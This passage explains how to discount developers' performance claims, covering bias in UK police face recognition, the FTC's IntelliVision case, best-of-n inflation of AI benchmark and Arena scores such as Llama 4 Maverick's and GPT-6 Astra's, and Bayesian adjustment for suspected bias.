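Breaking results down many ways can also create false alarms. Twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one difference that isn't real. The laboratory did not adjust for this, but chance is a poor explanation for its main findings on race, which had *p*-values below 0.001.

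### The police's case for a lower threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after police forces complained. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At the Home Office's figure of 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 such searches to 3,500.

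The documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and expressed confidence in the existing safeguards. Pete Fussey, who formerly served as an independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

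The police may be right that the higher threshold lost many genuine suspects. The laboratory used clear photos, but police often have a poor image from a security camera, which may score below the threshold even when the match is correct. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show whether they are right, because a "possible match" may be a stranger. A threshold low enough to return someone in every search would do best on this measure. To justify the lower threshold, the police would need to find out how many of the lost matches were the right person, for instance by rerunning solved cases at both settings.

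The real difference in false positive rates between groups is also uncertain. The laboratory's test database had equal numbers from six groups defined by race and sex, but in the arrest figures it cites, Black women account for about 1% of arrests in those groups and white men for 69%. If the 19 million custody photos have a similar mix, they include about six times as many photos of Black women as the test database and more than 400 times as many of white men. False matches usually come from the same group as the person in the picture, so the false positive rate would rise more for white men than for Black women, and the gap between them might be smaller in real searches than in the test.

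The results also depend on whom the police search for. When the laboratory reweighted its searches at a threshold of 0.70 to match arrests, Black women made up 9% of the strangers ranked first in the results, compared with 37% when it searched for all groups equally often. The 9% figure is still about nine times their share of arrests.

The main safeguard is that officers must check every match and look for other evidence before acting, but it is less dependable than the police had suggested. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. A year later, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know they needed further evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on a match in a small number of cases. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors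 Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes these findings from a Guardian report.

The software's maker did not commission this test, but the customer also had reasons to keep the result quiet. Ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and the Home Office had the final report in April 2025, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The public saw the report that December. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office and the police chiefs still refused to disclose the current threshold.

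The results apply to an old version of Cognitec's software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police use version 5.5, from 2020, while the company now sells version 5.9. Version 5.5 was still the right one to test because the police were using it, but a buyer of version 5.9 would need a new test.

### IntelliVision's "zero" bias

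IntelliVision sold face-recognition software for home security systems. It advertised the software as having "zero gender or racial bias" and claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In December 2024, the FTC accused the company of deceiving customers. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had no testing to support either claim. It had submitted its software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and NIST's public results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, more than 100 other algorithms had lower miss rates than IntelliVision's.

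IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. Like the repeated photos in the British test, extra pictures of the same person are a poor substitute for pictures of more people.

The case depended partly on what "bias" means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the complaint but did not accept that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group. Other definitions might consider the developers' intentions, or how carefully they tried to avoid differences. He argued that IntelliVision could have specified a definition. Because it hadn't, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

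Readers can reasonably apply the same rule and expect a claim of "no bias" that doesn't define bias to come with both error rates for each group. No limited test can support a claim of "zero" bias or Clearview's claim of "100%" accuracy.

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in January 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports. The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing. It also requires the company to keep records of each test's date, method and results, the number of photos and of different people, any demographic information it collected, and anything that contradicts the results. A buyer could ask any seller of face-recognition software for the same records.

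### What AI developers report about bias

A language model has no single threshold or fixed group of users, but it can still repeat stereotypes or work better for some people than others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish about these and other social impacts. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. Each is scored on how much detail it gives about seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance between groups, privacy and environmental costs. A score of 0 means no mention of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 a result with enough detail to interpret.

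Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. Google's launch reports averaged 1.33 on unequal performance between groups, the subject closest to a subgroup breakdown, while OpenAI's averaged 1.18, Meta's 0.75 and Anthropic's 0.67. A typical launch report therefore gave that subject little more than a vague mention.

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for papers on each subject, so those studies would cover it in detail. A developer's launch report covers a whole model and scores zero for each subject it leaves out. The scores also measure how much a report explains, not whether its methods were sound or the model did well. Even so, the developers' low scores show that a buyer will seldom find a usable breakdown in a launch report.

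Developers' reporting on bias has also become less detailed. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its early models, including Llama 2, but only vague statements for the most recent model in the study. The average score for bias reporting across developers fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, when only 11 models came out, so the decline may not have continued.

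Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One, at a for-profit developer, said that "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped the product or the business, or if regulation required them. Others blamed a lack of staff and good methods. The interviews suggest that some developers leave out results they could produce, but ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is.

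Outsiders can fill some of these gaps, since anyone with access to a model can test its answers for stereotypes. But they can't assess the energy used in training or the working conditions of data labelers unless the developer supplies the information. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned those working conditions.

### Innocent reasons for a missing breakdown

A developer may have no subgroup breakdown because it doesn't know the demographics of its test subjects. Photos from the web and questions to a chatbot rarely come with the person's race or age, and guessing these from a face or a name introduces errors. Asking people directly can raise privacy problems, since many don't want a technology company to record their ethnicity.

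Some groups are also too small to give a useful error rate. The British test included eight women and 16 men in its "Mixed and Other" category, and the National Physical Laboratory gave no separate error rates for them. This was reasonable, because one unusual person could have changed the women's rate by several points. The laboratory published the group sizes, so readers can see why the rates are missing.

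These obstacles can often be overcome. The laboratory recruited 401 people, mainly actors and film extras, who described their own ethnicity and agreed to the use of their photos. That would be a modest expense for a company selling face recognition to governments, but much harder for a small developer whose product sorts anonymous documents. Such a product may also have no obvious groups of people to compare.

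The most useful sign is whether the developer's claims match its data. A company that writes "we tested 900 adults and did not record their ethnicity" has explained the gap and its consequences. But if a company advertises equal performance for everyone without a subgroup breakdown, it can't use missing labels as an excuse, because it would need them to know that its claim was true. IntelliVision and Clearview's panel both made this kind of claim.

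A reader can also check the developer's earlier publications. If they gave detailed results for a previous model and the new report doesn't, missing labels don't explain the omission unless the test set changed. A report that gives results by sex but not by race, or hit rates for each group but only an overall false positive rate, deserves similar suspicion, because the developer may have had the missing figures too.

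If the report leaves this unclear, the buyer can ask how many people from each group were in the test, whether the maker recorded both kinds of error for them, and whether an outsider may run the missing comparison. A maker with an innocent reason can usually answer the first two questions without revealing anything private. If it has too few people or no labels, it can let someone with a suitable test set run the comparison. If the maker refuses all three requests, the buyer has no evidence that the average applies to the people they serve, though the refusal doesn't prove that the results are bad.

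## How much does reporting only the best result inflate a score?

A developer that runs a test ten times and publishes only the highest score will usually overstate how well its product performs, even though the product did get that score. On a typical AI benchmark, picking the luckiest run adds a few points. Picking the best of several versions that really differ can add much more, but that gain is genuine if customers receive that version. Developers seldom publish how many runs or versions they tried, so outsiders can rarely tell how much of a score came from picking the best.

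### The best of several runs

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of its score is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

A single run has about a 16% chance of scoring above 62.2%. If the developer runs the test ten times, the chance that at least one run scores above 62.2% is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%.

The table shows how far the best run exceeds the true score on average, if the runs differ only by chance.

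| Number of runs | Gain in standard errors | Gain on 500 questions (points) | Gain on 2,000 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The best of ten runs scores about 63.4% on the 500 questions, even though the model has not improved. The first few repeats raise the score the most, and going from ten runs to 50 adds only 1.5 points. Scores on small tests are much easier to inflate. On a test with 41 problems, like Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the best of ten runs would gain almost 12 points.

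These figures are too high for most repeated runs on the same questions, because a model tends to solve some questions every time and fail others every time. If it always solves 200 of the 500 questions, always fails 100 and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 200, its average is still 60%, but the standard error falls to 1.4 points. Reporting the best of ten runs would then inflate the score by 2.2 points instead of 3.4.

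A developer can remove the inflation by publishing the average of its runs. The average of ten runs is also more precise than the score from any single run.

### Picking a version and testing it again

Developers normally try many versions of a model while building it. This becomes a problem when they publish the same score they used to choose the best version.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions whose true scores vary by a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and luck adds another 2.2 points of variation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points, and the winner will score about 4.8 points above the group's average. Only part of that lead is real:

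real share = (true variation)² / [(true variation)² + (random error)²]

Here the share is half, so the winner is about 2.4 points better than the average version. If the developer tests the winner again on 500 new questions, its lead will average about 2.4 points. That second score is fair to publish, however many versions were rejected after the first test. But if the developer dislikes the second score and goes back to try another version, the new questions are also being used to choose the version.

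### Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

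In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to voters. Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results and added the released version to the site.

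Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores by using an internal version, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, according to Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

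Arena's statement shows that its early score did not describe the version of Maverick that people could download. LeCun's remark suggests that the problem went beyond Arena, but it doesn't show how much the other scores rose.

Using a different version of a model for each benchmark inflates a table of results more than choosing one version for all of them. Suppose a company has five equally good versions and ten benchmarks, each with a standard error of 2.2 points. If it picks the version with the best overall average, luck raises that average by about 0.8 points. If it picks the best version separately for each benchmark, the average rises by 2.5 points, and no single version achieved all the scores in the table.

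### Twenty-seven private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models on Arena's main leaderboard before launching Llama 4. Google had tested ten and Amazon seven. Arena shared the results with the developers, who could release whichever model they liked without disclosing the others' scores.

The researchers found the models by sampling 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. This method can misidentify a model, and the period favored a high count for Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. The count also leaves out 16 Meta models that the researchers found on Arena's image leaderboard.

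Nobody outside Arena and Meta knows how much Meta gained from reporting only its best score, because the private scores are not public. To show that a gain was possible, researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two.

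Arena replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. It gave the scores as 1054 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 and 27 points. If those are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in three. Arena is right that the experiment does not reveal a fault in its scoring, but a developer exploits this noise when it publishes the better of two scores. With margins this wide, the best of ten identical copies would gain about 18 points.

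#### How large is the gain?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions. They report a gain of roughly 100 points from ten versions in the main text, but 50 points from 20 versions in the appendix that explains the simulation. These figures cannot both be right, because if 20 versions gain 50 points, ten should gain about 41.

The appendix's figure is more cautious, but neither figure is an estimate of what happened on Arena. The gain depends on how much the versions differ in quality, and the researchers chose the size of that difference themselves, as Arena pointed out. The simulation also draws each version's true score and picks the highest, so its entire gain comes from finding a better model. It shows that choosing among versions gives developers an advantage, which is unfair to those who don't know they can do it, but it does not show that the winner's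 score is false.

The appendix estimates the effect of luck separately. If two models are evenly matched, the standard error of an Arena score after *n* votes is about 347/√*n*, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that reporting the best of 50 identical versions adds 17.7 points, but their formula is accurate only for very large numbers of versions. Multiplying the standard error by 2.25, the exact multiplier for 50 versions, gives 14 points. Arena estimates 11. The two sides are therefore much closer on the effect of luck than the argument about 100 points suggests.

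If a developer tested 27 identical versions with 3,000 votes each and reported only the best score, luck would add about 13 points to it. With 1,000 votes each, the fewest that Arena accepts, luck would add about 22.

Real differences between versions can raise the winning score more than luck does. In one of the appendix's examples, 50 versions have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes, the winner would score about 47 points above the average version. By the formula for the real share, about 43 of those points are genuine and 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias, while Arena says that any sizable boost must come from a better model. Arena's position is stronger as long as the company releases the version that won and its users want what Arena's voters want.

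The second condition is uncertain. Private testing also gives developers the voters' requests, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The copy trained without Arena data beat a Meta model 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. On the general knowledge test MMLU, the 70% copy scored slightly lower than the copy trained without Arena data, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

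The researchers advertise this as a gain of "up to 112%", which is itself the best of their results. Arena objected that an AI model had judged the answers and that ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at Arena's questions without getting better at others.

#### The critics' interest and Arena's changes

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI and had complained to Arena about how often its models appeared. The paper discloses this. Cohere's interest is a reason to be careful with the charge of favoritism. Arena denies the charge, saying that any developer could test as many private models as its capacity allowed and that Arena had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. Cohere's interest doesn't affect the arithmetic, though, and anyone can repeat it.

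Arena first responded that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, because a company could still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has done neither, according to its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, but Arena will not stop a test of an already public model once it has begun.

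Arena has made other rules stricter. If a developer shows a model on Arena before its public release, it must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the tested one, and Arena removes the score if it is not. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

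New votes reduce the inflation because they play no part in choosing the winner, but how quickly they do so depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If 3,000 private votes overstate a score by 13 points and Arena adds 2,000 new votes, about 8 points of inflation remain. If Arena counts only the new votes, the inflation disappears at once. Arena has sometimes discarded old votes, as it did for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards in July 2026. A reader who sees the "preliminary" label should wait before relying on a narrow lead.

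### The changing scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, took it down and put it back up about two hours later. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed. The last column of the table gives the figures on the page two days after the launch.

| Test and model | First copy | Changed to | September 5 |
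|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucinations, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (recent flaws), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
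| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Some of the changes made Astra look better. For a time, its hallucination rate was about a fifth of Sol's instead of a third, and its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics grew from 10 points to almost 20. Other changes were unfavorable to OpenAI. Sol's higher ExploitBench score reduced Astra's advantage on that test of hacking ability from sevenfold to about threefold, and both Anthropic models improved on HealthBench, which OpenAI had run itself.

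By September 5, OpenAI had reversed the changes that helped Astra most. The three that remained raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and its rivals' scores by 1.5 to 1.9 points. A company trying to keep its luckiest numbers would probably not have kept those three and reversed the others, though readers who saw the page on the first evening saw a comparison more favorable to Astra.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each available model's performance. This could easily explain the coding score. It explains Fable 5.1's drop of almost 10 points in mathematics less well, although that is only four answers on a test of 41 problems.

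OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% figure for ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. In a footnote on its page, it attributes the 5.5% figure to a limit of 300 turns, which it says real customers would not face. Readers therefore have to choose between two imperfect measures of how much Astra improved on Sol.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, were more suspicious. They told Forlini that a company can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly and that higher scores help its marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical report on Astra had "barely any details" about the hallucination test and did not give the number of questions. With 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, so a second run could easily give 2%. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is below half a point, and luck would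 be a poor explanation for that difference.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He said the model, its settings, the harness and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

The archived pages fit Chen's account at least as well as the Stanford researchers' suspicion. Astra's and Sol's hallucination rates fell and rose together, which looks more like a change in the test or its grading than one lucky run. An outside test also found a large improvement, with hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol, according to TNW. But without a record of OpenAI's runs, outsiders can't rule out that the company picked some of the better ones.

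#### The maximum at any effort

OpenAI discloses one kind of selection in a note under the tables on its page: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The company tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort and publishes the highest score.

Reporting the score from the best effort level is reasonable when more effort clearly helps, because customers can choose the same level. When the levels perform about equally, the highest score is partly luck. With six equally good levels, it would exceed the true score by 1.27 standard errors on average, or 2.8 points on the 500-question test. The best level may also differ from test to test, so a customer who uses one level for everything should expect somewhat lower scores than those in the table.

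OpenAI sent journalists a draft page that listed Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published page listed 99.9%. ARC Prize had measured both scores, each at a different effort level, so OpenAI probably replaced one with the other. The change was small, but it shows how a reported score can rise without anyone improving or retesting the model.

### Signs of selection in a published report

The number of runs is the most useful thing to look for. A careful report gives that number, the average and the spread. If a developer writes that it ran a test five times and averaged the results, choosing the best run cannot have inflated the score. If the developer gives only one score and no count, the reader can't tell whether that score came from the only run or the best of 20. Readers also need to know how many versions the developer tried, which Arena's leaderboard still does not show.

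Phrases such as "up to", "as high as" and "best result" usually mean that the developer chose the figure from several. A reader should look for the typical figure nearby and treat its absence as a warning. OpenAI's note about effort levels means much the same as "up to", but it is in small print below the tables, where many readers will miss it.

Different settings for different tests are another sign, because they give the developer more chances to find a good score. OpenAI's footnotes disclose that it gave Astra extra written instructions on a coding test called FrontierCode, removed the six-hour limit on a hacking test called ExploitGym, and changed how the model's memory worked on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI says that the coding instructions were similar to those in its own product, that it had not tuned them for the test, and that the time limit made little difference. These claims may be true,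 and a company that discloses its settings deserves more trust than one that doesn't, but the reader still can't see which other settings OpenAI tried.

The choice of benchmarks can mislead even if the developer ran each one only once. OpenAI's tables have 38 rows with scores for both Astra and Sol, and Astra did better in every one. Some of the leads are small, such as 60.3% against 59.9% on LifeSciBench, and chance would normally reverse a few leads that small. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on several tests, including banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. Astra is better than Sol at many things, but someone who read only OpenAI's tables would not learn that it is worse at some.

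An empty cell may also hide an unfavorable comparison. OpenAI left Fable 5.1's cell empty for Artificial Analysis's coding index, on which TNW reports that Fable 5.1 scored 70 and Astra 67. Fable 5.1 was only days old, so its score may not have been available when OpenAI prepared the page. OpenAI did include other comparisons that Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

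Benchmarks that have disappeared since the developer's last release are harder to notice. Like a drug company's unpublished trials, they may be missing because the product did badly. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on 20 benchmarks with 500 questions each. If the developer reports only the ten on which the new model's score rose most, it will seem to have improved by about 2.4 points on average.

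A reader can check for dropped tests by comparing the developer's last two launch tables and listing the tests that appear only in the older one. Developers often have a good reason to drop a test, such as scores close to 100% or faulty questions, and OpenAI published its reasons when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. If the developer gives no reason and outsiders still use the benchmark, the reader should look up the new model's score on it before believing that the model has improved in every area.

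## How far should a reader discount a developer's number?

A reader can calculate how much reporting the best of ten runs inflates a score. For most other warning signs, such as a favourable test set or an undisclosed harness, the reader has to estimate how many points they might have added and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty matters more than most people expect. In the example below, a reported score of 90 becomes about 84, and even an infinitely large test would hardly change that.

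### Score, bias and random error

A reported score has three parts:

reported score = true performance + bias + random error

True performance here means how the product would do in the reader's own use.

Suppose a developer reports a score of 90 with a standard error of 1. The reader had expected about 80, with a standard deviation of 5, based on outside tests of similar products. After looking at how the developer ran the test, the reader thinks the developer's choices raised the score by about 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4 on that estimate.

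The reader first subtracts the expected bias, which leaves 90 − 3 = 87. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of this corrected score is 1² + 4² = 17, and the variance of the earlier expectation is 5² = 25. The less certain the earlier expectation is, the more weight the report gets:

weight on the report = 25 / (25 + 17) = 0.60

new estimate = 80 + 0.60 × (87 − 80) = 84.2

new standard deviation = √(25 × 17 / (25 + 17)) = 3.2

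The developer's score was 10 points above what the reader expected. In this calculation, about four of those points come from the product, almost six from bias and hardly any from luck. The table shows how the answer changes with the reader's view of the bias.

| Reader's view of the bias | New estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 1.0 |
| Exactly 3 points | 86.7 | 1.0 |
| About 3, give or take 2 | 85.8 | 2.0 |
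| About 3, give or take 4 | 84.2 | 3.2 |
| About 3, give or take 4, with an infinitely large test | 84.3 | 3.1 |
| About 3, give or take 20 | 80.4 | 4.9 |

An infinitely large test would remove the random error but not the uncertainty about bias, so the estimate would only move from 84.2 to 84.3. Halving the uncertainty about bias helps far more, cutting the final uncertainty from 3.2 points to 2.0. A developer that wants readers to believe its score should therefore publish its settings before paying for another 10,000 test cases.

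The reader in the last row has almost no idea how the test affected the score, so their estimate rightly stays close to what it was before they saw the score.

The result depends on the numbers a reader puts in. A reader who wants to ignore a report can always claim to be very unsure about its bias. The earlier expectation can also have the same bias as the new report if it came from other developers' own scores. And the formula assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, which works badly near 100%, where a score has little room to rise. The formula is still better than the usual shortcuts of accepting the number as reported or ignoring it.

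### How medical researchers adjust for bias

The method comes from research on combining medical studies. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Rebecca Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues objected to confidence intervals that cover only random error when researchers suspect other errors too. (This is not the Turner who compared antidepressant trials with the FDA's files.) They pointed out that a bias of known size would only shift the estimate, but uncertainty about its size should also widen the interval.

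They tried this on eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from making antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one was a randomized trial, and several compared treated women with women from earlier years.

Four assessors, who were the paper's own authors, read each study alongside a checklist of possible faults. For each fault, they estimated what effect the study might have appeared to show even if the injection did nothing. Each assessor then marked a range they thought was twice as likely to contain that effect as not. They used this range because people judge it better than a wider 95% range.

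| | Odds of antibodies, treated vs untreated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.28 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Adjusted for all biases | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.56 |

Adjusting for bias moved the estimate only slightly, but almost tripled its variance. The shift was in the treatment's favor because some faults had hidden part of the benefit. For example, a study that wrongly counts healthy women in both groups as having antibodies makes the injection look less effective than it is. Adjusting for bias can therefore increase an estimated benefit as well as reduce it.

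The largest study lost the most information. The first round of adjustment nearly doubled its standard error, leaving it with about a quarter of its apparent information. Small studies changed less because they were already imprecise.

This method depends on the assessors' opinions. When Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues used each assessor's ranges separately, the four results ran from 0.25 to 0.31, so the choice of assessor made little difference here. But the four assessors were coauthors, who may think more alike than strangers would. The method is also slow. Each assessor needs about two hours per study, and whoever fills in the checklist needs at least three more.

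The method does not cover unpublished studies or selectively reported outcomes, which the paper says researchers should deal with first. That gap is serious for a developer's report. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, a later paper by Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, set out to combine expert judgement of each trial with measurements of bias from large collections of past trials, which would leave less to opinion.

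### When the claim is a yes or a no

Many claims, such as a developer's announcement that its product passed a test or beat a rival, have no score to adjust. The reader can instead compare how likely a good product and a poor one would be to get such a report. If the chances are 95% and 60%, as in the earlier example of a hurried safety test, the ratio is 1.58, and a reader who was 50% confident that the product is good should become only 61% confident.

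Suppose a demanding test passes a good product 45% of the time and a poor one 17% of the time. A single pass would raise a reader's confidence that the product is good from 50% to 73%. But if the developer can run five independent tests and announce any pass, a good product will have a pass to announce 1 − 0.55⁵ = 95% of the time, and a poor one 1 − 0.83⁵ = 61% of the time. An announced pass would then raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only 61%.

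With the same numbers, a good product would have about a 5% chance of doing badly on all five tests, and a poor one about 40%. If the reader learned that this had happened, their confidence that the product is good would fall from 50% to about 11%. Makers seldom announce such failures, so the reader usually has to infer them from what is missing.

### What silence means

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why buyers should read a withheld result as bad news. Suppose five makers have tested their products and scored 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Each can publish its true score or say nothing. If nobody publishes, buyers will assume that each product scored the average, 70. The makers with 80 and 90 will then publish, because their scores are higher than that. Buyers now know that the unpublished scores average 60, so the maker with 70 publishes too. That lowers the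 average of the unpublished scores to 55, and the maker with 60 publishes. Only the worst product is left, and buyers can infer that it scored 50.

The argument holds only if publishing costs makers nothing, buyers can trust a published score, and buyers know that every maker has one. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers might withhold information even when publishing it would not hurt the company's earnings. One reason is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have the information. A maker with a bad score can then withhold it and look the same as a maker that never ran the test.

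In the table, each of the five makers has only some chance of having tested its product, and buyers can't tell which ones did. A maker that has a score publishes it if the score is better than buyers would assume if the maker published nothing.

| Chance that a maker has a score | Scores that makers withhold | What buyers should assume from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 50 | 57 |
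| 50% | 50 and 60 | 66 |
| 10% | 50 and 60 | 69 |

Buyers rate a silent maker's product 20 points below the average of 70 if they are certain that the test took place, but only about 4 points below if they think the chance is 50%. In the second case, makers with below-average products can hide them with little penalty.

Before drawing conclusions from a missing result, a reader should ask how likely the developer is to have it. A developer that reported a cheap, popular benchmark for its last three models almost certainly ran it on the fourth. A start-up that doesn't mention an expensive new test may never have run it. A missing result is also weaker evidence of a bad score when the developer has another good reason to withhold it, for instance if publishing it would help someone attack the product.

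Real readers tend to be too trusting. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, some participants chose whether to reveal information to others. These senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not skeptical enough when senders revealed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The senders correctly predicted the receivers' reactions on average, so they had good reason to expect that withholding bad news would help them.

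### Turning a sponsorship effect into a discount

Psychiatric drugs are one of the few products for which someone has measured the average effect of a maker's involvement. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.17 standard deviations, and dividing that by the average lead of 0.35 gives the headline figure of 49%.

Reversing a 49% increase takes a cut of about a third, not 49%. If a trial without the sponsor would have shown a lead of 100, the sponsored trial shows 149, and returning to 100 means removing 49/149 of that lead. In general, an increase of *r* needs a discount of *r*/(1 + *r*).

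But Oostrom also writes that removing the sponsorship effect would reduce a sponsored drug's lead "by about 50%". Both this figure and the 49% increase come from dividing 0.17 by 0.35, but the increase requires 0.35 to be the lead without sponsorship, while the reduction requires it to be the lead with sponsorship. In the paper's tables, 0.35 is the average over all treatment arms, slightly less than half of which had a sponsor, so it is neither.

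| If 0.35 is ... | Sponsored lead | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| the lead without sponsorship | 0.52 | 33% |
| an average of otherwise equal arms, about half of them sponsored | 0.44 | 39% |
| the lead with sponsorship | 0.35 | 49% |

The placebo arms also pull the average down, so the right discount for a drug's lead over a placebo is closer to a quarter. A third is therefore a reasonable but rough figure for published psychiatric trials as a whole. The confidence interval for the 0.17 alone corresponds to discounts from 17% to 44%.

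The discount applies to the drug's lead over the placebo, not to its raw result. If 50% of patients improved on the drug and 35% on the placebo, the lead is 15 points, and a one-third discount reduces it to 10. Cutting the 50% by a third would give about 33%, wrongly putting the drug below the placebo.

The discount should also be smaller for newer trials. The effect in trials published after 2005 is about 0.07, which corresponds to a discount of about a sixth. Pre-registered trials may need almost no discount.

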